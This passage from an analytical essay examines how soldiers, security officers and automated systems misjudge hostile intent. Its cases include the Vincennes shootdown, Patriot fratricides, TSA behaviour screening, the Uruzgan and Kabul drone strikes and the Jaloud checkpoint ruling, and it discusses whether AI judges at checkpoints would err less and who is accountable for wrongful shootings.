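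Developers have since released much stronger models, which probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. No one seems to have published a test of a current model on shoot/no-shoot decisions, so people outside the companies and armed forces don't know how well one would do. A more capable model could detect more details, such as a child's head behind a seat or a driver squinting into the sun, but it would still have to guess whenever a bomber and a harmless driver looked alike.

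### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

The best-known case of a crew misjudging intent while using an advanced machine is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

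The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and suggested that stress had led the crew to distort what they saw. One sailor had reported a military code. The investigators thought his equipment was still pointed at the airport and had picked up a different aircraft there.

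The machine detected and tracked the airliner correctly, but people misclassified it and misjudged its intent. The crew's equipment made these mistakes easier to make. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read successive numbers on a small screen to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. A later explanation for the reported dive is that the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft that was descending elsewhere. If so, someone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

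The warning procedure also failed. The ship sent ten warnings, but seven went out on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. The other three, on the civilian distress frequency, did not identify the flight clearly enough for its pilots to be sure the messages were for them. The ship's crew took the silence as a bad sign, as soldiers at checkpoints did when drivers had not heard them shouting.

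David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was climbing and he detected no fighter radar. His ship was not fighting gunboats, so he had less reason to expect an attack. Bhutia and colleagues' program might not have helped the Vincennes, because an airliner flying towards the defender counts as "suspicious" under its definitions, and one it can't distinguish from a bomber may count as "hostile".

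### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can recognise a target and recommend firing, or fire on its own if its operators allow it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the system at a Patriot battery in Kuwait wrongly classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

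A British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft and was working without its full communications links, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. The operators accepted the software's classification, which they had little means of testing.

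On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, which allowed them to fire because they were in an automatic mode. Earlier, an American F-16 pilot had destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto him, mistaking it for an enemy radar, but nobody died.

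The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Counting the two jets, at least two of the roughly 11 targets that Patriot engaged were friendly. That is a far better record than soldiers had at checkpoints, largely because ballistic missiles are easier to classify, since they move very differently from aircraft. The Tornado was a worse case because the Iraqi air force did not fly during the invasion, so any alarm about an anti-radiation missile launched from an Iraqi aircraft was bound to be false.

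The panel criticised a largely automatic way of operating that relied on crews to trust the software. This approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, when there is no time for debate. But with many friendly aircraft flying, it allowed a rare classification error to destroy two jets and kill three people.

### A school in Minab

Intelligence can also be wrong about a place. A strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*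 (2026), Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the reports about old intelligence are right, planners were wrong about what the building was, which could have happened without anyone misreading the children's behaviour. Up-to-date information could correct such a mistake, but a newer photograph of a van would not show what its driver intends.

### Reading behaviour at airports

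The largest known attempt to spot bad intentions from behaviour used human observers. From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deployed officers across the country to watch airline passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The ACLU's *Bad Trip* (2017), which draws on more than 13,000 pages of TSA documents, puts the cost by 2015 at $1.5 billion or more. Officers looked for over 90 behaviours, including yawning, whistling and being late for a flight.

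Some signs covered opposite behaviours. A passenger could attract suspicion by looking down or by constantly looking at others, and by giving too little detail or too much. In Minneapolis, a traveller who did not want to chat seemed to an officer to be evading questions, so the officer sent him for extra screening. A sign that appears whatever people do has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published counts in 2010. They covered the period from May 2004 to August 2008, including the early trials:

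| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Passengers at airports with the programme | About 2 billion |
| Sent for extra screening | About 152,000 |
| Referred to police | About 14,000 |
| Arrested | About 1,100 |

Fewer than 1% of the people whom officers sent for extra screening were arrested, mostly over matters such as immigration status or outstanding warrants. None of the arrests is known to have stopped a terrorist. The GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports that used the programme, at least 23 times in total. The auditors didn't know whether officers had been watching then, so these were not necessarily misses. The programme may also have deterred somebody, which arrest counts would not show.

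Research gave little reason to expect better results. In a 2006 review, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people's success rate at spotting lies was within a few points of 50%. ACLU lawyers later found this review in the TSA's files. In 2008, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found no scientific evidence to support using signs of fear or nervousness to infer future behaviour or intent. Officers also applied the list badly. Internal investigations recorded cases in which they exaggerated behaviour or reported behaviour that had not occurred.

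A camera could prevent officers from reporting yawns that never happened, but it would not make yawning better evidence that someone has a bomb. The Department of Homeland Security tested a similar approach, called Future Attribute Screening Technology, which measured heart rate, eye movements and similar signs. Nature reported in 2011 that the department put its accuracy at about 70% in the laboratory, where researchers had told some volunteers to carry out a disruptive act. At that accuracy, almost every alarm at an airport would be false because so few passengers are attackers.

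### Scanners and gun alerts

Detecting weapons is easier than judging intent because an object either is a gun or is not. In the summer of 2024, New York police tried scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations. In 2,749 scans, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. About nine in ten alerts were therefore wrong, although only about 4% of scans produced a false alarm.

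The machine misclassified what it scanned, but the procedure limited the harm because officers looked in a bag and let the person go, which took a little time and caused some annoyance. Police did not say whether the knives were illegal. They also did not search everyone the scanners cleared during the trial, so the number of weapons that got through is unknown.

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software that looks for guns in security-camera video flagged a student's empty Doritos bag as a possible weapon at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student, Taki Allen, was sitting outside after football practice. Police officers arrived with their guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

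Omnilert's system mistook a crisp packet for a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended because its purpose was to send a possible threat to humans for a quick check. The company was right that a reviewer can quickly tell a crisp packet from a gun, but the check did not help because the principal acted on the alert without knowing the result. The police might have stayed away if the cancellation had automatically gone to everyone who had received the alert.

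## Whether a judge without fear would misread people less

No published test shows a machine inferring hostile intent reliably. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, still expects machines to treat civilians better than soldiers do one day, partly because a machine has no fear and no life to lose. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives reasons that add up to this argument when applied to a checkpoint:

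1. Soldiers often shoot too soon because they are afraid and in danger.
2. A machine does not need to protect itself.
3. It can therefore hold fire until it has better evidence.
4. It will therefore kill fewer harmless people.

He adds that machines could have better sensors and could combine information from more sources than a person can. They also need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe, as he says the crew of the Vincennes did.

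Much of Arkin's evidence is about cruelty, which is a different problem from misjudgment. He cites a 2006 survey in which about 10% of American soldiers and marines in Iraq reported hitting or kicking civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. A machine without anger would presumably not mistreat civilians this way. But investigators found that most of the soldiers in the Army's shooting files had followed their rules, so the argument depends on whether fear made them misread people.

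Arkin is also more cautious than his conclusion suggests. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects such machines "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. He did not propose them for the counterinsurgency wars of the time, which would exclude a checkpoint in Baghdad, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He lists telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. But his point about fear applies to any war, and drone crews offer a partial test of it because the people they watch can't hurt them.

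### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Early on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages contained instructions for insurgents to prepare to attack the force, and the crew of an American gunship spotted vehicles a few miles away, heading towards the village.

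The vehicles held more than 30 civilians. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes students, shopkeepers, people with medical appointments and men hoping to find work in Iran. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety.

Major General Timothy McHale investigated what happened next, and his report is about 2,000 pages long, including interviews and other records. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the military's record of the radio and cockpit conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, and the geographer Derek Gregory, in *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), reconstruct the night from these documents.

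The soldier who directed aircraft for the team made up his mind almost at once. "Those vehicles are bad," he said at 4.55 a.m., adding that they would have to work on getting "enough to engage". He had planned for the gunship to fire ahead of the vehicles to block their way. He put that off when a Predator drone became available, because its better camera might show weapons, which would justify destroying the vehicles. So the travellers never got the warning that gunfire ahead might have given them.

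The Predator's crew was in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida watched the same video. Over the next three hours, the crew and the air controller found a hostile explanation for almost everything the passengers did:

| Time | What they saw | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.12 | Vehicles on the road, within minutes of the drone's arrival | "Definite tactical movement" |
| 5.29 | Cold patches on the passengers' chests | Weapons under their clothes |
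| 5.40 | A scuffle, or perhaps a man helping a child into a car | Possible use of human shields |
| 6.17 | Passengers getting out to pray | Something the Taliban do |
| 7.08 | Vehicles driving west, away from the troops | Possibly circling round to attack from the side |
| 7.38 | Two possible children | Young teenagers, old enough to fight |

The analysts in Florida were better at noticing evidence of innocence, though they too confirmed rifles that weren't there. When they first reported a child, the drone's camera operator swore and the pilot asked why they were so slow to report rifles. An analyst later wrote that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces [friendly troops] to be flanking". The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that passing jets had frightened the vehicles off their course. The pilot never told the air controller about the analyst's objection, and the analyst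 had no way to reach the controller herself.

McHale's team asked the controller whether the travellers could have done anything to prevent the attack. He answered, "travelled north". Driving south towards the troops and driving west away from them had both looked like attacks.

At 8.46 a.m., two helicopters destroyed the vehicles about 12 kilometres from the troops. (Holder also gives 21 kilometres, measured to the village, but the smaller figure is close to the seven miles in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).) The vehicles rarely went faster than 10 mph on those roads, so even if they had turned round and driven straight at the troops, they would have taken about 45 minutes to arrive. That is 180 times as long as Philip Root's soldiers had to judge the van. The American rule that "imminent" need not mean immediate made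 it possible to call the strike self-defence.

The strike killed 15 or 16 people according to the military, or 23 according to village elders, and wounded 12. The helicopter crew stopped firing after noticing brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that women and children were there. Nobody found any weapons.

McHale found no breach of the law or the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike went against General McChrystal's instructions on protecting civilians. He called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and criticised two command posts for failing to analyse the situation. McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Such a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. The Air Force investigated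 the drone crew at McChrystal's request, but it does not seem to have announced any punishment.

### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence reports had warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla, a very common car in the city.

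Surveillance crews followed the car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He picked up colleagues, visited the office and loaded containers of water, which the crews thought might be explosives. They also suspected a laptop bag, because intelligence suggested that the airport bomber had used a similar one. Children came out to the car when Ahmadi reached home, and the missile hit it in the courtyard.

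The military at first said it had stopped an imminent attack, then admitted its mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

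Arkin's argument holds only if waiting produces better evidence. In Kabul, waiting mainly gave the watchers more ordinary acts to misinterpret. Suppose each thing a harmless driver does has a 10% chance of looking suspicious. The chance that two or more of his acts look suspicious is 3% if observers watch him do three things, but 45% if they watch him do 15. Longer observation helps only if the observers also count the acts that suggest he is harmless.

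### How much fear explains

Neither drone crew could have fired out of fear for its own safety. In Uruzgan, the ground commander was in the most danger but was also one of the more patient people involved. He expected an attack and could not see the vehicles, yet he let the situation develop for hours. McHale praised him and wrote that the crew's bad reporting had "wasted" the time he had gained. At 8.20 a.m. a colonel at Bagram, far from the fighting, telephoned another headquarters to press for a strike, though it is uncertain whether this affected the ground commander's decision.

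Fear for other people may still have played a part. The Predator's pilot told McHale's team that he had made "the most conservative call". One of the questioners, a former brigade commander, understood "conservative" to mean holding fire, but the pilot meant protecting the troops on the ground. Arkin also lists the ability to act "conservatively" among the advantages of machines. He means that they can hold fire, but an army could just as easily program them to put protecting its troops first.

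The crew also seems to have wanted to attack. The pilot and camera operator talked about the vehicles as an attractive target, and one of the Florida analysts thought this desire impaired their judgment. Holder blames their task more than their feelings, arguing that once the crew had to find weapons, adult men and threatening movements, they looked for evidence that would make a strike lawful and stopped asking who the people were. He acknowledges that one incident can't show how common this is.

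Two notorious mistakes don't show how often drone crews misjudge people, because crews who correctly hold fire are rarely investigated. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Joint Staff study on civilian casualties, found in a separate study that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed jets to cause civilian casualties. This suggests that taking the crew out of danger isn't enough to protect civilians. It doesn't show that safety makes people careless, because drones may have had harder missions and their crews may have had less training in avoiding civilians.

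Drone crews have misidentified Americans too. In April 2011 a crew in Nevada killed a marine and a Navy medic in Helmand province after mistaking them for Taliban. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a mission spread over four locations, with an analyst in Indiana, while a platoon on the ground was under fire.

Fear does increase mistaken shootings, as the experiment with Dutch police officers showed. But a judge without fear can still go wrong by giving evidence the wrong weight. Suppose that the intercepted messages in Uruzgan justified an 80% belief that the vehicles were hostile, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that attackers are a fifth as likely as ordinary travellers to drive away for two hours, and a tenth as likely to bring children. If the two signs are independent, they reduce the odds to:

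4 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.08

That is a probability of about 7%. (All these numbers are illustrative.) The crew explained both signs away, so their confidence did not change.

A program could avoid this mistake if its designers decided in advance how much each sign counts, because it could not start treating driving away as a way of attacking halfway through. This advantage supports Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment. But designers could build the crew's reasoning into the program, for example by having it treat any route that might eventually lead back to the troops as threatening. Bhutia and colleagues' program already treats an unidentified aircraft as more dangerous than a known airliner.

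### What a machine at a checkpoint protects

A machine that guards a checkpoint has no life to lose, but the people behind it are still at risk. Suppose, as before, that a suspect car holds two people and that a bomb would kill eight. If a machine replaces one soldier who would have been among the eight, the bomb would kill seven. The probability of attack that justifies firing rises only slightly, from 20% for an unselfish soldier to 2 / (2 + 7), or about 22%, for the machine.

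An AI judge may be much more patient than a frightened soldier who values his own survival far above a stranger's, provided its designers make it count every life equally, though commanders might prefer that it favour their own soldiers.

The calculation changes if the machine stands 200 metres up the road with nobody near it. A bomb there would destroy the machine and kill only the bomber. If only lives count, no suspicion could justify shooting the driver while he is beside the machine. It could ask him to stop, then look into the car and wait. Arkin's claim that robots "can truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant" is most convincing in this case.

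Checkpoints might not even lose many machines. By the earlier estimate for Baghdad, each would lose about one every two and a half years, even if every bomber chose to blow up a machine.

But most bombers want to kill people, so they would probably drive past the machine. The soldiers would then face the same fast car as before, with less road left. The machine would need a barrier that could stop the car, and the queue would have to be short to keep waiting families out of the bomb's reach. It would not need a gun or the ability to judge intent, since most of the benefit comes from keeping people at a distance. A gate with a camera and a loudspeaker might work nearly as well.

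### Whether troops may kill to save a robot

An army that puts machines in front of its soldiers has to decide how to respond when someone threatens only the machine. The American definition of hostile intent covers threats against US forces and other "designated persons or property" but does not mention unmanned systems. American troops could claim a right to fire if their commanders counted the machine as part of their forces or designated it as property they may defend. They could also argue that losing it would impede the mission.

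American rules for guarding sites at home are stricter, allowing deadly force to protect only certain kinds of property, such as assets vital to national security, or weapons and explosives that would be dangerous if stolen. An armed robot might qualify because someone could steal its gun, but an unarmed one with a loudspeaker probably would not. Those rules don't govern a checkpoint abroad, though a commander could apply the same distinction there.

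British criminal law requires force in self-defence to be reasonable, and a court would probably not think it reasonable to kill a man who was about to damage a robot but threatened no people. Soldiers might still be allowed to shoot him under their rules of engagement, or because he was a known enemy fighter whom they could lawfully attack.

Governments have sometimes treated the loss of a machine as less serious than the loss of a life. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate. Retaliation by a state differs from self-defence by a guard, but the same reasoning applies to a suspect car beside a robot.

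The machine would behave as Arkin hopes only if it had orders to treat itself as expendable. If programmers copied the American rules for soldiers, it might have authority to kill to defend itself.

### Software that looks for civilians

A machine could also help soldiers misread people less often without deciding anything itself. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US military.

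They found that in about half the incidents in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken the civilians for the target. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. A more accurate missile does not help when troops have misidentified the target. Sometimes troops misinterpreted how people looked or behaved, and sometimes they had correct information about an enemy but attached it to the wrong person or vehicle, as the soldiers in Kirkuk did with the dark Opel.

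Lewis and Ilachinski think AI is good at narrow, well-defined tasks, and they suggest starting with software that would:

- watch the area around a target and alert the crew when someone new enters it;
- compare recent pictures with the ones planners used to estimate the danger to bystanders, and point out changes such as extra parked cars;
- warn the crew if the vehicle they are following is no longer the one they started with;
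- recognise protected symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments.

None of these tasks requires a machine to infer intent, but they can still be difficult. For example, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) points out that many military sensors now work in infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see.

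In the Uruzgan strike, human analysts warned the crew about children more than three hours before the helicopters fired, but the crew disputed the warning until the children were described as teenagers. A software alert giving the crew the same warning might have done no better. It would have had more effect if it had also gone directly to the ground commander. Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest that software could pause an attack when it detects a risk to civilians, which would be harder to ignore than a message.

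In Kabul, an alert about people near the car might have led the crew to wait until the children had moved away, but it would not necessarily have saved Ahmadi. If the crew expected a bomb to kill about 180 people, as the one at the airport had, the threshold for firing was about a 0.6% chance that he was a bomber with one person in danger from the missile, and 5% with ten. A crew that was nearly certain he was a bomber would have been far above both thresholds, so evidence that he was not one would have mattered more than the alert.

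Lewis and Ilachinski propose software for that too. Analysts routinely record a suspect's visits to places linked with the enemy, but they have no similar process for visits that suggest he is harmless. Ahmadi, for example, had stopped at the aid organisation's office during the day. CNA argues that this one-sided approach also contributed to the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz.

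An alert that a car contains civilians would go off almost constantly at a checkpoint, because nearly every car does. It would be more useful if it sounded only when a soldier was about to fire at a car with a child in it. A false alert would make him hesitate, which is dangerous only if the car holds a bomb. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, so soldiers might well heed the alert. They might also come to treat silence as permission to shoot, which would be dangerous if the system missed a child. Some of the robots the Army tested in 2022 had trouble detecting short people.

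### Missing context and unfamiliar situations

Critics object that machines lack context. A camera can record people getting out of a car before sunrise, but interpreting the footage requires knowing that many Muslims pray at that hour and that Hazaras had reasons to travel in groups at night. The human drone crew also got this wrong, as did the Afghan troops at Khod, despite their local knowledge. The troops said that nobody drove down from there at night with lights on unless they were coming to fight.

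Software could at least store more background information than a tired crew can remember. CNA describes a system, still under development in 2023, through which aid organisations could report their locations in a form that military computers can read. Such a system might have identified Ahmadi's office. But for most cars at a checkpoint, only the people inside know the missing context. The system would not explain why a particular driver is speeding, because people don't notify the army about a funeral or a pregnant sister.

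Another objection is that machines fail when they meet something unlike their training data. Soldiers have this problem too. Nobody had trained the Israeli troops in Gaza to expect shirtless hostages with a white flag. People can sometimes work out what a strange scene means, and newer AI models can do some of this too, but no published test shows how well the models do it when someone's life is at stake.

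Designers could have a program report that a scene is unfamiliar and leave the decision to a soldier. That works best when there is time, as in Uruzgan. When a car is 15 seconds away, the soldier would be handed the hardest cases with little time to think. If the program held fire whenever it was unsure, attackers would try to look unusual. Treating anything unusual as a threat would endanger the half-blind driver and the family rushing to hospital. Holding fire is safer for civilians, and it is much easier to accept where a barrier or an empty stretch of road protects the soldiers.

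### One error at every post

Copies of the same program make the same mistakes. Suppose people in a region start carrying a new kind of gas cylinder on their cars, and each guard has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a bomb and shooting. With a different guard at each of 1,000 checkpoints, about ten guards would make the mistake. If one program ran all 1,000 checkpoints and also had a 1% chance of making the mistake, there would be a 99% chance that it made the mistake nowhere and a 1% chance that it made it everywhere. The average is ten checkpoints in both cases, but if the program did make the mistake, it would affect 100 times as many checkpoints as the guards' mistakes typically would.

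Guards' judgements are not fully independent either, because guards share training, orders and rumours. If soldiers in Iraq learned from the escalation-of-force procedure to fire when in doubt, as one Army investigator thought, then soldiers at many posts shared the same error, and nobody could correct it with a software update.

The main reply is that engineers can correct software everywhere at once. If each post meets one of these cars a month, the faulty program would cause about 33 shootings a day, while ten mistaken guards would cause ten a month. An army that fixed the program within a day would do less harm than one that took four months to retrain the guards. It would also be easier to notice about 33 similar shootings in a day than ten scattered over a month.

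But an army can correct a mistake only after finding out that the people it shot were harmless. In Iraq, units often closed a case without learning who the dead were. A program would leave better records of what its cameras showed, but someone would still have to search the car, identify the people and report the result. If a particular kind of error happened only once a year across the whole country, even careful investigators might take years to see a pattern.

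Corrections can also make things worse. Lewis and Ilachinski report that forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few had harmed civilians. Analysis later showed that total harm to civilians had increased, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. A bad software update could spread a similar mistake to every checkpoint overnight.

Engineers can limit this danger by trying an update at a few posts first and keeping the old version ready. They could also require two separately built programs to agree before either recommends force. This would reduce false alarms but increase missed threats, and it would help much less if both programs were trained on the same soldiers' reports.

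## Who answers for a wrong judgment

Retraining guards or updating software may prevent more mistaken shootings, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for one that has already happened. When a soldier kills a harmless driver, investigators usually ask whether he honestly believed he was stopping an attack, and whether that belief was reasonable given what he knew. If both are true, he has normally not committed a crime or broken his orders.

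Countries combine the two parts differently. In an American court-martial, a soldier who pleads self-defence must have had reasonable grounds for expecting death or serious injury, and must have believed the force he used was necessary. In English law, an honest belief is enough even if it was unreasonable, though a jury may doubt that anyone really held a very unreasonable one. The force must still have been reasonable for the situation the soldier thought he was in. The European Court of Human Rights accepts an honest belief held "for good reasons".

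A belief can seem reasonable just because everyone in the unit shares it. Gaston describes American soldiers in Helmand who saw a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can. Afghans used these cans for water and fuel, but insurgents also used them for bombs. The soldiers associated the can with bombs and shot him on sight. He had no weapon or bomb-making materials. If the whole unit had learned the same association, a colleague would probably have called the belief reasonable, even though a jerry can is very weak evidence that someone is an attacker.

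A former senior American commander who led training in Afghanistan gave Gaston a similar judgment about a woman who shines a light at troops when they break into her house at night. He thought this showed hostile intent: "You're illuminating me to the enemy." But she might equally have wanted to see who was in her house.

### How rarely soldiers were punished

Lawyers told Gaston that self-defence shootings were hard to investigate because investigators deferred to what the soldier had perceived and nobody was sure what the standard was. Investigators had little to check the soldier's account against, and the soldier was often the main witness. Stock terms could make investigation harder still. One US military lawyer said that terms like "hostile intent" and "imminent threat" had become so common that "it rolls off the tongue", and a report that uses them may contain little about what the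 person who was shot actually did.

In July 2005 the US military told the Los Angeles Times that it investigated every fatal shooting by its personnel. But its spokesman, General Alston, knew of no soldier disciplined for a checkpoint shooting. The military seldom published its findings. Baghdad police had reports of American forces killing 33 unarmed civilians in the city between 1 May and 12 July that year.

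The spokesman may not have heard of every reprimand, so his remark doesn't prove that there were none. But it fits the Army files, in which Gregory found that investigators had recorded violations in only five of 154 cases. The soldiers who shot Nicola Calipari also went unpunished, and the Italian prosecution of the gunner failed over jurisdiction. No one has published a complete count of checkpoint shootings and the punishments that followed, but the rate of punishment was evidently very low.

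Families often learned nothing from these inquiries. In June 2005 a soldier shot Salah Jmor, a visiting Swiss citizen, on a Baghdad motorway, and Switzerland asked for an explanation. The Pentagon had begun an investigation, but Jmor's brother said no American investigator had contacted the family. He had been driving the car, so he was the best witness other than the soldiers.

### Deference to the soldier

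The main argument for this leniency is that a soldier can't control who is in the van. Two gunners may each see a van speeding toward them and fire for the same reasons, but one stops a bomber and the other kills a family. Punishing only the second gunner would punish him for bad luck.

Leniency may also help an army learn from mistakes, because a soldier who expects prison for an honest one has a reason to hide it or to describe the dead man as an insurgent. Fear of prosecution can also make soldiers hold back. Gaston found this among many European soldiers, who were unsure of the legal limits and feared criminal charges at home. Their restraint probably saved some civilians, but a guard who hesitates can also be killed.

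These are good reasons not to punish the gunner, but they don't justify ending the inquiry with him. If his belief was reasonable because of poor training or false information, someone else was responsible for the training or the information. The European Court of Human Rights made this distinction in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In Gibraltar in 1988, British soldiers killed three members of the Irish Republican Army after their superiors told them the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were planning an attack, but they carried no detonator and their car contained no bomb. The court did not fault the soldiers for acting on what they had been told. By ten votes to nine, it still held that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

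### Jaloud v. the Netherlands

In 2014, the same court examined a checkpoint shooting in Iraq. Khairullin, in *ECHR, Jaloud v. The Netherlands*, reproduces much of the judgment. At 2.12 a.m. on 21 April 2004, people in a car fired at Iraqi guards at a checkpoint in the south-east of the country, then drove away. Six Dutch soldiers came to help. About 15 minutes after they arrived, a Mercedes approached at speed, hit a barrel in the middle of the road and kept going. The Dutch lieutenant fired 28 rounds, and some of the Iraqi guards may have fired too. Azhar Sabah Jaloud, a 29-year-old passenger, died of his wounds.

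A Dutch military court accepted that the lieutenant had mistaken friendly fire from across the road for an attack. It held that he could rely on "putative self-defence", meaning self-defence against an attack he wrongly believed was happening. But an honest and reasonable mistake might justify opening fire without justifying all 28 shots. Under the rules on his soldier's card, he had to fire no more shots than necessary and stop as soon as he could. The court did not decide whether he had done either.

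Jaloud's father argued that the Netherlands had not investigated properly, and the European court agreed unanimously. It found four failures:

- The Dutch court never received the record of the Iraqi guards' statements, or a list of which guards had fired and how many rounds.
- Nobody kept the lieutenant from coordinating his story with other witnesses before questioning him, more than six hours after military police arrived.
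- The autopsy was inadequate. The report was very short and had no pictures.
- Someone lost the bullet fragments from the body, which might have helped to show who had fired them.

The court held that the Netherlands had to carry out an independent and reasonably prompt investigation that could show whether the force was justified and identify anyone who deserved punishment. The investigation also had to involve the family as far as their interests required. The court did not find that the lieutenant had committed a crime or colluded with anyone, and it pointed out that a soldier facing charges needs such an investigation for his own defence. It also rejected the Dutch argument that Britain or the United States was responsible, because a Dutch officer was directly supervising the checkpoint.

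Seven of the judges who agreed with the result thought the court had been too demanding. Dutch personnel, fearing they would be taken hostage, had left the hospital where Iraqis performed the autopsy, and separating the witnesses could have left the checkpoint short of guards. *Reflections on Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) also argues that the judgment took too little account of military operations. The objections about the autopsy and the witnesses are fair, but they don't explain why the guards' statements never reached the Dutch court or how the bullet fragments disappeared.

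The Netherlands had to pay Jaloud's father €25,000, according to Fox News' *EU rights court finds Dutch probe of Iraq checkpoint death faulty*. But under the court's case law, paying damages alone doesn't fulfill a state's duty to investigate. The United States does not belong to the European human rights system, so an Iraqi whose son died at an American checkpoint could not bring such a case against it.

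### What a condolence payment admits

American law lets foreigners claim compensation for some harm that US forces cause abroad, but not for harm from combat. Army lawyers often put checkpoint shootings in that category. Commanders could instead offer a condolence payment, which in Iraq was normally at most $2,500 for a death. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that the military had made more than $29 million in condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan over four years.

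Commanders made the payments to express sympathy, without admitting fault or legal liability. By paying, they usually conceded that American forces had caused the harm and that the victim had probably been a civilian, since they were not supposed to pay for dead insurgents. For a family that had lost its main earner, quick money could matter more than a legal finding. But the family could not learn from a payment why the soldiers had fired, and accepting it did not give them a right to the investigation file.

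The size of a payment is a poor guide to blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655 up to $300,000 per victim, again without admitting liability. That was 120 times the usual maximum in Iraq. Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, while an Iraqi family had to rely on the local commander. More recently, Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

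### A threshold that someone approved

An investigator can examine the threshold that somebody set, before the car appeared, for the program to classify a car as hostile. Unlike a soldier, the program has no belief to examine, and it can't lie about what its sensors recorded.

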